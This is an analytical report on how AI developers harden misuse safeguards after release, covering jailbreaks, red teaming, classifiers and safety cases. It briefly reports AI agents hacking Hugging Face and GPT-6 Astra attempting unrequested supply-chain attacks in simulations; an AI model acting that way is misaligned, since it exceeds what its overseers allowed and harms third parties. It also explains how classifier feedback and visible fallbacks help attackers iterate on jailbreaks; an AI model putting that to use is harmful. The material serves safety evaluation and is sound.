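# Strengthening AI Safeguards After Release, and What It Means for Safety Cases

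## Background: safeguards, jailbreaks and safety cases

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, and some of what they learn could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore release their models with safeguards, which are measures that make a model harder to misuse. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they add protections around it, such as filters that check each conversation and rules about who may use which features. Developers keep changing these safeguards after release, closing gaps that attackers find and loosening filters that get in the way of ordinary work.

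### How a request passes through the layers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working malware to break into a company's network. The chatbot is a hosted model, which means it runs on computers the developer controls and the user reaches it over the internet. Several safeguards are meant to stop the user from getting a useful answer.

The first safeguard is refusal training. After a model's main training on text, the developer trains it further on examples of requests to decline, and it will then usually refuse similar requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, explains in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that current safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its capabilities in place, so an unusual prompt may still get the model to comply. Newer models resist such prompts better, but not always. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported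 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests built to get past its refusals on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The next layer is classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and can block a response. An input classifier checks the request before the model answers. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trains its classifiers from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the list to write many sample conversations, and the classifiers learn from these. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 machine-written attacks on a Claude model,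 refusal training alone stopped 14%, and adding classifiers raised this to more than 95%.

Running a strong classifier on every conversation takes a lot of compute, so *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into two stages. A probe, a very simple classifier that reuses the main model's calculations, screens all traffic with almost no extra compute. It passes anything suspicious to a stronger check, which assesses the request and the answer together. The probe can be oversensitive because it only escalates conversations and never refuses them.

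According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a request for malicious software, Anthropic can steer the reply away from harm by automatically adding instructions to the system prompt, the text that specifies how a model should behave in a conversation. In a narrower set of cases, the company stops the reply altogether.

Some misuse shows up only across many conversations. To find it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together. Human reviewers can examine what the automated systems flag. They are slower, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them better at judging ambiguous cases. If our user turns out to be building an attack piece by piece, the developer can issue a warning or close the account. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).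 The total shows the scale of enforcement but is weak evidence of how many of those users were dangerous.

The user may also work for the company in question and want to test its defences. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) explains that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on its context, so a safeguard based only on content will misjudge some requests, however strict it is. The usual response is vetted access, in which the developer checks who a person is and what the work is for, then relaxes some safeguards for that person.

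### Which layers can change quickly

Vetted access also shows how much of a model's protection lies outside the model. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, they have identical weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds) and differ only in their safeguards. A developer that can sell one model with two sets of safeguards can also replace the safeguards on a model already in use.

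The quickest changes edit a setting or a piece of text. Within hours, a developer can in principle ban an account, narrow a vetted-access programme, reword the system prompt or lower the score at which a classifier blocks a response. Teaching a classifier to recognise a new kind of attack takes more work, because someone has to produce examples, retrain the classifier and check that it has not started blocking harmless requests, but the main model stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that probes are relatively easy to retrain, while larger custom-trained classifiers take longer to develop. Anthropic says it can rapidly adapt its written list of rules as new attacks appear.

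Refusal training is slower to update than other safeguards. To change what the model itself declines to do, the developer has to retrain it and then repeat the safety tests, because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of attack may also start refusing, say, ordinary medical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial workaround. OpenAI trained Astra in advance so that its refusals can become stricter for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The company can now apply the stricter behaviour to an account without retraining the model.

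All of this depends on the developer hosting the model, so that every request passes through systems the developer controls. A new classifier can then apply to all users at once, and attackers cannot keep using the old version. The developer can also monitor traffic to learn what attackers are trying. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of this control. Users can run their copies without the surrounding filters, and the Frontier Model Forum cites research in which a few dozen harmful training examples were sometimes enough to undo a model's refusal training.

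### Jailbreaks, red teaming and false positives

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. Jailbreaks vary widely in how many requests they work on. For example, a homework assistant might be allowed to give hints on arithmetic exercises but never the final answer. A wording that extracts the answer to one long-division problem but fails on the next page is a narrow jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would work on nearly every exercise in the book. The difference matters for severe misuse because a person trying to make a weapon needs help with many connected problems, and a narrow jailbreak does not get them very far.

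Researchers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak universal. Cunningham and colleagues use the term for a strategy that consistently works on a majority of the test questions in one domain. In an earlier contest, Anthropic counted only jailbreaks that produced detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. The claim that "no universal jailbreak was found" is therefore weaker under the contest's rule, because a jailbreak that answered nine of the ten questions would not have counted.

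Such statements come from red teaming, in which people try to get past safeguards with the developer's consent. The testers may be employees, specialist firms, government bodies or members of the public who are rewarded for each weakness they report. Who does the testing affects the result. For one version of the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report that no participant in their reward programme found a jailbreak that got the system to answer every question in close to full detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

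Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless requests, an error called a false positive. For example, a classifier might mistake a student's question about college chemistry homework for one about chemical weapons. Making a classifier stricter generally catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's first classifiers raised the share of requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues ran the newer system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 in every million. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false positive rate could be lower.

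Developers sometimes accept more false positives at launch than they want in the long run. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber capabilities, and acknowledged that its classifiers would still block some benign uses. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5, it promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Both companies therefore announced around the time of release that their safeguards would change, partly by becoming looser.

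### Capability thresholds

Developers apply their strongest safeguards only to some models. Most large developers have published policies that set capability thresholds, which are predefined levels of dangerous ability at which stricter requirements begin. Under OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model meets the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach this level. It had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

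Anthropic also sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, though it said it was somewhat uncertain about this judgment.

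If a model is below a capability threshold, its developer can argue that it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if every safeguard fails, so a jailbreak would do little more than embarrass the developer. Once the model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer make that argument, and the case for release rests largely on the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual procedure in two steps. The developer first assesses the model's abilities. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer then adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with them in place, is acceptable.

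### The safety case

A safety case is one way to set out that decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to be used in a particular setting. Its three essential parts are a claim about safety (the "objective"), an argument for the claim, and evidence for the argument. The paper adds a fourth component, the scope, which states the conditions under which the case holds. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to show otherwise. The claim also has to concern outcomes, so proof that a developer followed its own testing procedure is not enough unless the developer can explain why the procedure keeps the risk acceptably low.

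An invented miniature for a chatbot's misuse safeguards might look like this:

- Claim: public release of this chatbot will not raise the yearly risk of a mass-casualty chemical attack above a limit fixed in advance.
- Argument: an attacker would need detailed answers to many questions, and the safeguards make these so slow to obtain that almost every attacker will give up or lose access first.
- Evidence: expert red teamers worked for 2,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and monitoring caught nearly all of the misuse that testers staged.
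- Scope: the case covers the hosted version, with the tested classifiers running, for as long as no universal jailbreak is known.

A real safety case would break the argument into many smaller claims and support each one separately. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines a worked example that uses red teaming to estimate the effort needed to evade the safeguards. A mathematical model then converts that effort into an estimate of risk, accounting for how dangerous the AI's help would be and how many people might seek it.

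Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. They spread there after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following fixed design rules was enough. A developer typically writes the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator then decides. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics object that safety cases can create false confidence, because an adequate one is hard to write and review.

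The last two lines of the miniature show a further difficulty for AI safeguards. The evidence concerns the classifiers that the red teamers attacked, and the scope rests on the assumption that nobody will do better later. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude, and 339 people took part over seven days. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, so a safety case written on the fifth day would have cited a clean record. Over the last two days four participants got through all eight, one of them with a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal. The contest was made easier for attackers by an automated grader, which gave immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week. On a live service, it pointed out, it could investigate users who repeatedly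 set off the classifiers, and update the classifiers if it discovered a weakness.

That reply is reasonable, and it makes the argument depend partly on work the developer has yet to do. A safety case made at launch describes a system that will change and will face attackers who learn. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers update the safety case after release, for example when a new jailbreak appears. Whether the original case may rely on future repairs depends on how quickly and reliably developers can make them.

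## What counts as hardening after release

Hardening after release is a change that a developer makes to a model's safeguards, once users have access, to make misuse harder. Developers also use the word "hardening" more loosely. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* reported that when OpenAI opened a limited preview of its GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, it said it had spent several weeks "hardening" the system against real-world attacks. All of that work took place before the public could use the models, so it does not count as hardening after release.

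The words "so that" refer to the developer's purpose. If a developer retrains a classifier and the new version blocks no more attacks than the old one, the change is still an attempt at hardening, but a failed one, and only testing can show whether an attempt succeeded.

The phrase "once users have access" is ambiguous because many models reach the public in stages. A small group of trusted partners could use GPT-5.6 before its general release in July. Those partners already had access, so a fix made during the preview counts as hardening. But it is weak evidence of how the developer would cope with millions of users it doesn't know. Any claim about hardening should therefore specify who had access at the time.

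### Changes that resemble hardening

Fixes made before release are the easiest to confuse with hardening after release, because they often involve the same people and tools. Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that the company addressed all of their findings before launch. This work made the safeguards stronger on launch day, but it is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a bypass that attackers are already using. A developer can postpone a release if a repair takes longer than expected, but once the model is released, attackers can use the gap until it is repaired.

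Developers also fix weaknesses by releasing a new model, though this does nothing for older models that people can still use. xAI acknowledges in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that earlier Grok models would help with serious crimes and that planted instructions could hijack them. It added measures against both problems to Grok 4. OpenAI similarly trained GPT-5.6 on extra examples of requests that its previous models had handled badly.

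The distinction is harder to draw when a developer retrains a model and keeps its name. OpenAI notes that the scores it gives for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from those it published at launch. Retraining counts as hardening if the new version replaces the old one for everyone, because attackers can then no longer reach the weaker version. If both versions remain available, attackers can still choose the old one.

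Some repairs are meant to contain a model's own behaviour rather than prevent misuse by people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by restricting internet access and monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Google also uses "hardening" in this sense. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, it describes signals from its monitors for model misbehaviour as a "flywheel for our hardening efforts".

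Prompt injection is a borderline case because the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them while working for the user. A fix made after release still fits the definition, since the attacker is deliberately using the model for a harmful purpose. Google DeepMind (2025) describes securing models against such attacks as "an ongoing process".

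Finally, developers loosen safeguards after release. The day after Claude Fable 5 launched, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards passed the question to a less capable model. By the time Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* appeared, Fable 5 was answering the question normally. A change like this doesn't necessarily make misuse easier. If the classifier now lets homework questions through but still catches questions about weapons, it has become more accurate. If Anthropic only raised the score needed to trigger the safeguards, some dangerous questions may now get through too. The answer to the protein question doesn't show which change Anthropic made, so a developer that relaxes a safeguard needs to measure missed attacks as well as false positives.

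### The main kinds of hardening

The most familiar kind of hardening is closing a reported bypass. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces each reported jailbreak, mitigates it and then tests again. Reproducing the jailbreak confirms that the report is genuine and shows which layer failed. The second test matters because a fix may block the exact wording in the report but miss a close variant. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that when Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic first rerouted certain risky prompts to a weaker model and later added a new layer of protection.

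A developer can also strengthen safeguards without waiting for someone to report a bypass. OpenAI said at launch that it would continuously run automated red teaming on GPT-5.6 during public use, with software generating and refining attacks. This may let the developer find a weakness before an outsider does. The developer can also schedule this work, whereas it can repair a reported bypass only after someone has found and reported it.

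Better detection and enforcement are another kind of hardening. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI can monitor it more closely, apply stricter blocking, ask the user to apply for vetted access, remove advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

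Hardening a system for banning accounts means changing its rules or how it detects misuse, for example by training a detector to recognise a pattern of misuse that it used to miss. A ban is not in itself hardening. If OpenAI bans an account under rules that were in force on launch day, an existing safeguard is working as intended. A rising number of bans could reflect better detection, but it could equally reflect more misuse or more users.

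The bluntest option is to narrow or withdraw access. A developer can remove a feature, require proof of identity, exclude certain countries or take the whole model offline, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. Taking the model offline works even when nobody yet understands the bypass, but it also cuts off every legitimate user, so a developer is unlikely to do it for long.

Developers often combine these measures. A developer might respond to a bypass by withdrawing a feature within hours, spending a week retraining a classifier, and then restoring the feature with closer monitoring. Only the first two steps are hardening in the strict sense, because restoring the feature loosens a safeguard. The product may still end up better protected than it was before the bypass.

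### What developers promise at launch

Developers usually tell users in launch documents that safeguards will change, but they differ in what they commit to. A developer may admit a known weakness, describe a routine it follows for all its models, or promise a specific change by a set date. Outsiders can hold a developer to a dated promise much more easily than to a routine.

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it is taking a more conservative approach "as we continue to strengthen the system against adaptive attacks", meaning attacks that change in response to the defences. That phrase alone describes only routine work, but the rest of the card shows that OpenAI released the model expecting to make further repairs. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model, and it reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, which had found several in GPT-5.6, expected to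 find similar ones with more testing.

Anthropic sounded more confident when it launched Fable 5 a month earlier, calling the safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It emphasised one known weakness, that its classifiers were too strict, and mainly promised to reduce false positives. It also conceded that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and said it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. A user who read only the promise to refine the safeguards might expect them to get stronger, but Anthropic mostly meant that they would flag fewer harmless requests.

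Google describes something closer to a general routine. In an update on its AI principles and practices, Google (2025) says it will "deploy and evolve mitigations", including protections against jailbreaks. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on monitoring and account enforcement after launch. According to Zvi's summary, Google uses various signals to watch for intentional misuse and acts against accounts. Users can learn from these statements that Google expects to keep working on misuse, but not which weaknesses it expects to fix.

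xAI's card for Grok 4 dates from August 2025, so it may not reflect the company's current practice. xAI wrote that it would "continually improve", and that it was exploring additional safeguards for "future models". The second phrase describes replacement, which would leave Grok 4 as it was. The card also states that the existing measures "curtail a majority of the risk", without estimating how much remains. In one test of harmful multi-step tasks, Grok 4 still complied 14% of the time, even without a jailbreak. xAI published the weakness but attached no planned repair to the figure.

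None of these statements gives a date by which a particular safeguard will become stronger. This is reasonable, because a developer cannot schedule a fix for a jailbreak that nobody has found, and a detailed account of a known gap could help attackers. But a developer could promise a maximum response time for serious reports, or a date for publishing new test results, without revealing anything useful to attackers. Without such commitments, outsiders have little way to tell whether a company is still steadily improving its safeguards or has moved on to its next model.

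### Three release strategies

How much a developer relies on later hardening depends partly on how it chooses to release the model. A developer can start with strict safeguards and relax them later. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6, describing its approach as "starting conservatively and improving based on what we learn from real-world use". Users could retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 routed certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

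Under this strategy, the developer's early mistakes mostly hurt legitimate users. These users also supply much of the evidence for fixing the mistakes, because they complain when a safeguard blocks ordinary work. Attackers who succeed have no reason to report it, so the developer hears more about excessive strictness than about missed attacks. This creates steady pressure to loosen the safeguards.

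The opposite strategy is to start with broad access and add restrictions when the developer sees misuse or finds that the model is more capable than expected. This keeps false positives low, but mistakes can harm the victims of misuse. It makes most sense for models that could do little damage even with weak safeguards. xAI used similar reasoning about cyberattacks. It judged Grok 4's basic refusal policy sufficient because AI models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out complete attacks. It added dedicated filters for biological and chemical weapons, where Grok 4 was stronger.

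OpenAI combines the two approaches. GPT-5.6 began with strict limits on the most dangerous cyber work, but anyone could use it for tasks such as debugging and looking for flaws in code. OpenAI argued that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so broad access would help defenders more than attackers. It warned that this advantage might shrink as models improve. If it does, OpenAI will need to tighten permissions that were reasonable at launch.

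The third strategy is to hold a model back until its safeguards are ready. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview but did not release the model to the public, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Anthropic considered the model's cyber capabilities too dangerous for public release, so it instead gave selected technology partners access through Project Glasswing to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Just Security, Anthropic said it wanted to release models of this class widely once it had made progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs".

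Two months later, Anthropic judged that it had done so, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with the new classifiers. It limited Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Delaying the public release gave Anthropic time to build the safeguards, but it could not fully test them with vetted partners, who have little reason to attack a system they already have permission to use. Members of the public could first attack the safeguards on launch day, and Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 for repairs before the end of June.

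The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and draws attention away from securing the infrastructure that attackers would target. Whether the second point holds depends on how people use the delay. Two months could help if software companies use them to fix flaws, but an organisation outside the programme cannot use the model to find its own flaws. The delay also helps less if another developer releases a similar model in the meantime.

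A developer can instead hold back part of a model. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, while most customers could use Astra for other work. If OpenAI later gives more people those capabilities, it will be loosening a safeguard, even if it introduces better classifiers on the same day. Whether the overall risk rises or falls will depend on how well the classifiers replace the access limit.

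Google's delay with Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model on 30 September, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and general access on 13 October. In between, only members of Google's Fairwind Program could use it. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google improved its protections against misuse when it opened the model to everyone. Those improvements came after release only for Fairwind members, who already had access.

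### A hard case: Fable 5's hidden limits

One change to Fable 5 is difficult to classify. Its system card disclosed that the model would give less effective help with developing frontier LLMs (the most advanced language models), including designing specialised chips and setting up large training runs. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the cyber and biology safeguards, which notify users when a weaker model takes over. Under this change, Fable 5 would keep answering, and users would not know that Anthropic had limited it.

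According to the system card quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic could apply the limits by altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction (with a "steering vector"), or doing a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers objected strongly. A scientist comparing models, for instance, could publish misleading results without knowing that the restriction had weakened Fable 5's answers. Anthropic announced a change the day after launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to a company post quoted in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 "starting this week". Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on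 policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that Anthropic kept the restriction itself.

This is arguably a stronger safeguard, because a flagged user now gets an answer from a weaker model, and that answer may be less useful than one from an impaired Fable 5. That depends on how severely Anthropic had limited Fable 5, which the system card passage does not specify.

The safeguard could also be called weaker, because a visible fallback shows users immediately that a request has triggered the classifier. Someone trying to evade it can reword the request and see whether the notice disappears. With the hidden version, they would have had to judge from the quality of the answer whether it had been triggered. Immediate feedback also made Anthropic's 2025 contest easier for attackers.

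The change is best described as disclosure, since Anthropic altered how a safeguard acted in order to tell users when it was acting. The stated purpose was to be open with users, so the change does not count as hardening, and it probably made evasion slightly easier for determined users. Some critics would deny that the restriction was ever a safeguard. Anthropic defended it partly as a way to avoid speeding up AI development by companies that break its terms, but someone who sees building a rival model as ordinary competition would call it a commercial restriction.

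The disclosure may still help Anthropic improve the classifier. Researchers can now see when a harmless request triggers the fallback, and they can complain. Under the hidden version, they would have received a disappointing answer without knowing that a safeguard had caused it.

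## What testing shows on launch day

On launch day, a developer knows how its safeguards held up against the testers it chose, in the weeks they had. OpenAI gave its four private testing organisations a little over five weeks with GPT-5.6 before the general release. After the release, anyone with an account could attack the safeguards for as long as the model stayed available.

Launch evidence therefore describes a model's safeguards only as they were when tested, and it can leave three questions open: whether the shipped version is the same as the tested one, whether fixes for known bypasses work, and whether other bypasses exist. A careful developer can answer the first two by testing the exact version it ships and checking every fix, but it can never be sure that its testers have found every bypass.

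### Testing one version and shipping another

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, while preparing classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argued that the classifiers and its other measures met the standard it had set for models that might help people with basic technical training obtain such weapons. But its largest tests with human attackers involved earlier classifiers. In one, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. In the public contest of February 2025, the four participants who got through every question each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

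Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than the ones these testers attacked, and it wanted them to block fewer harmless requests. It acknowledged that they might be less robust as a result.

To connect the old results to the new system, Anthropic ran automated tests on near-final versions, called release candidates. It replayed successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, a programme that pays people to report weaknesses. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing. Anthropic also applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to produce a test set of 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

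The reasoning is that if the new classifiers outperform the old ones on the same attacks, they should also do at least as well as the old ones against people. This is useful evidence, but people wrote the replayed attacks to get past the old classifiers, and someone facing the new ones would look for different weaknesses. Anthropic also ran this comparison on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model it had already released.

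People also attacked the release candidates. Anthropic reports that its bug bounty and other red teaming found several jailbreaks, most of which produced much worse answers than an unguarded model would. It doesn't give the hours or number of testers for this work, so readers can't compare it with the 3,000 hours spent on the older system. It also doesn't state that any release candidate was identical to the version customers received.

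Even a test of the right version can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's release candidate blocked 64.6% of a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test, and 100% of the questions from an internal study on planning an attack. Anthropic never expected to block every question in the public tests, because the people who wrote them had left out the most dangerous questions for safety reasons. The two lower figures therefore don't by themselves show that the safeguards failed.

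A family of models can create the same gap, because a developer may not protect every model in the same way. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and treated all three as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology. It gave Sol and Terra new classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer while a second system checks it, but it did not give them to Luna, the cheapest model. OpenAI measured its best automated jailbreak against Sol, so the result is weak evidence about Luna.

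Sometimes testers change the safeguards on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) turned off GPT-6 Astra's cyber classifiers to see whether the model would attempt cyberattacks that nobody had requested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. This result describes the model's own behaviour, not how well the classifiers prevent misuse. Similarly, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assessed GPT-5.5's cyber skills, its testers switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version refused to help.

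Most published results also come from outside the live service. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company ran its evaluations offline except where the card notes otherwise. To bring its tests closer to real use before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke OpenAI's rules. When it tried the same method on GPT-5.5, whose actual violation rates it knew, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.2. The method is a good way to forecast everyday violations but is less useful for forecasting attacks, because the old conversations can't contain a jailbreak designed later for the new model.

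### Making a fix and verifying it

GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of a fix that nobody outside the company could confirm at launch. In spring 2026, OpenAI asked AISI to test the model's safeguards against a set of malicious cyber requests. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that got the model to produce prohibited content for every request. The jailbreak also worked in sessions where the model acted over many turns. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* relays AISI's account, which matches OpenAI's description of the jailbreak.

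OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. The updates may have been entirely successful, but AISI's evidence on launch day was that its experts had broken an earlier configuration in less than a working day.

OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red teamers, and it reports that the launch configuration blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that those campaigns found and verified. So OpenAI checked some of its fixes on the version it shipped. This doesn't replace the missing check, because the safeguards could block those jailbreaks and still miss AISI's.

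Checks of a fix also differ in difficulty. The easiest is to repeat the original attack, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6. It had used software to search for universal jailbreaks, and it tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the Sol model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. With blocking turned on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks in OpenAI's first internal campaign, and on 0% after OpenAI added further protections.

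This is better evidence than OpenAI simply saying it had fixed the problem, because it includes measurements from before and after the fix. OpenAI rightly limits the claim to "this attack", since a close variant might still get through. A harder test is to ask the people who found the jailbreak to break the repaired system, because they know which changes to try.

Developers' wording often makes it hard to tell how far a fix has got. In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it had "effective remediations available" for all the potentially effective jailbreaks its testers had found, and it cited an experiment in retraining classifiers as evidence that it could respond quickly. But a remedy can be available before anyone has installed it, so a reader deciding how much to trust the statement would want to know whether Anthropic had installed each remedy by launch and who had tested it afterwards.

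### Known bypasses and unknown ones

AISI tested GPT-5.6's safeguards in several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI made improvements. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round before launch, often within hours. Some worked during long tasks, such as looking for flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public tests of cyberattack skills.

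OpenAI says that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI reported. It makes a stronger claim about the four private organisations, whose findings it says it had fully addressed. OpenAI does not say whether AISI confirmed the last set of fixes.

If OpenAI's changes had blocked a whole family of attacks, AISI should have needed more time or a very different approach in the next round of testing. OpenAI doesn't report how the search time changed between rounds, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were getting harder to break or AISI kept finding similar weaknesses. AISI expected more testing to turn up similar jailbreaks, which suggests the latter.

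OpenAI also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search for jailbreaks automatically. A single A100, a common AI chip, would need about 80 years to do the same work. The company used several search methods, including training a model to produce attacks. AISI's experts still kept finding universal jailbreaks. A large search can make the remaining weaknesses harder to find, but its size doesn't measure how many remain.

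A better clue to how many weaknesses remain would be how often separate testers find the same ones. If AISI and the private organisations had mostly reported the same jailbreaks, that would be some reason to think few others existed, but if their reports hardly overlapped, many more would probably still be undiscovered. A developer could publish the degree of overlap without describing any jailbreaks, but OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 tests does not include it.

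OpenAI's own measurements also showed that unknown bypasses were possible. OpenAI tested its monitoring system, which decides whether to block a conversation, on deliberately difficult examples. The system caught 94.8% of the dangerous examples in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity. It would probably catch a larger share of ordinary misuse, but skilled attackers also try to produce difficult cases.

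Sol's own refusals had improved less than the protections around it. Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 when OpenAI attacked it without the classifiers. In a test of refusals on the most serious biology requests, Sol responded safely 94.3% of the time, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. The argument that Sol launched with stronger safeguards therefore rested mainly on the new classifiers and monitors. OpenAI says it later invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra.

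OpenAI said of the launch that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked "roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those of earlier models. This means the system became more cautious, but not that risk fell tenfold. If the old safeguards blocked 100 requests per million and the new ones block 1,000, the extra 900 could come from criminals, security students or both. The figure also leaves out anyone who had a working jailbreak, because the safeguards would not have blocked them.

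### How much privileged access matters

OpenAI points out that its testers had help that real attackers would not have. AISI could read the exact wording of the policy the safeguards enforced and the reasoning of the monitor that judges suspicious conversations. It could also see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. The four private organisations could see the reasoning and labels too, through a special connection that otherwise behaved like the ordinary product. OpenAI says this let them probe likely weak points "far more systematically" than they could have as customers.

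An ordinary attacker whose request fails may not know whether the model refused or a classifier blocked it, or which words were responsible. Someone who can read the monitor's reasoning can correct the mistake on the next attempt. AISI's "within hours" therefore probably understates how long an equally skilled outsider would have needed in July 2026.

The testers' extra information is a weaker objection to the finding that the jailbreaks exist. A tester needs that information to discover a jailbreak, but an attacker may not need it to use one. If the finished jailbreak is text, an attacker who comes across it can paste it into an ordinary account. Attackers also have advantages that AISI lacked: there are more of them, they have no launch date to meet, and they can share what they learn. The ordinary product also gives them some feedback, since users can see when it blocks an answer.

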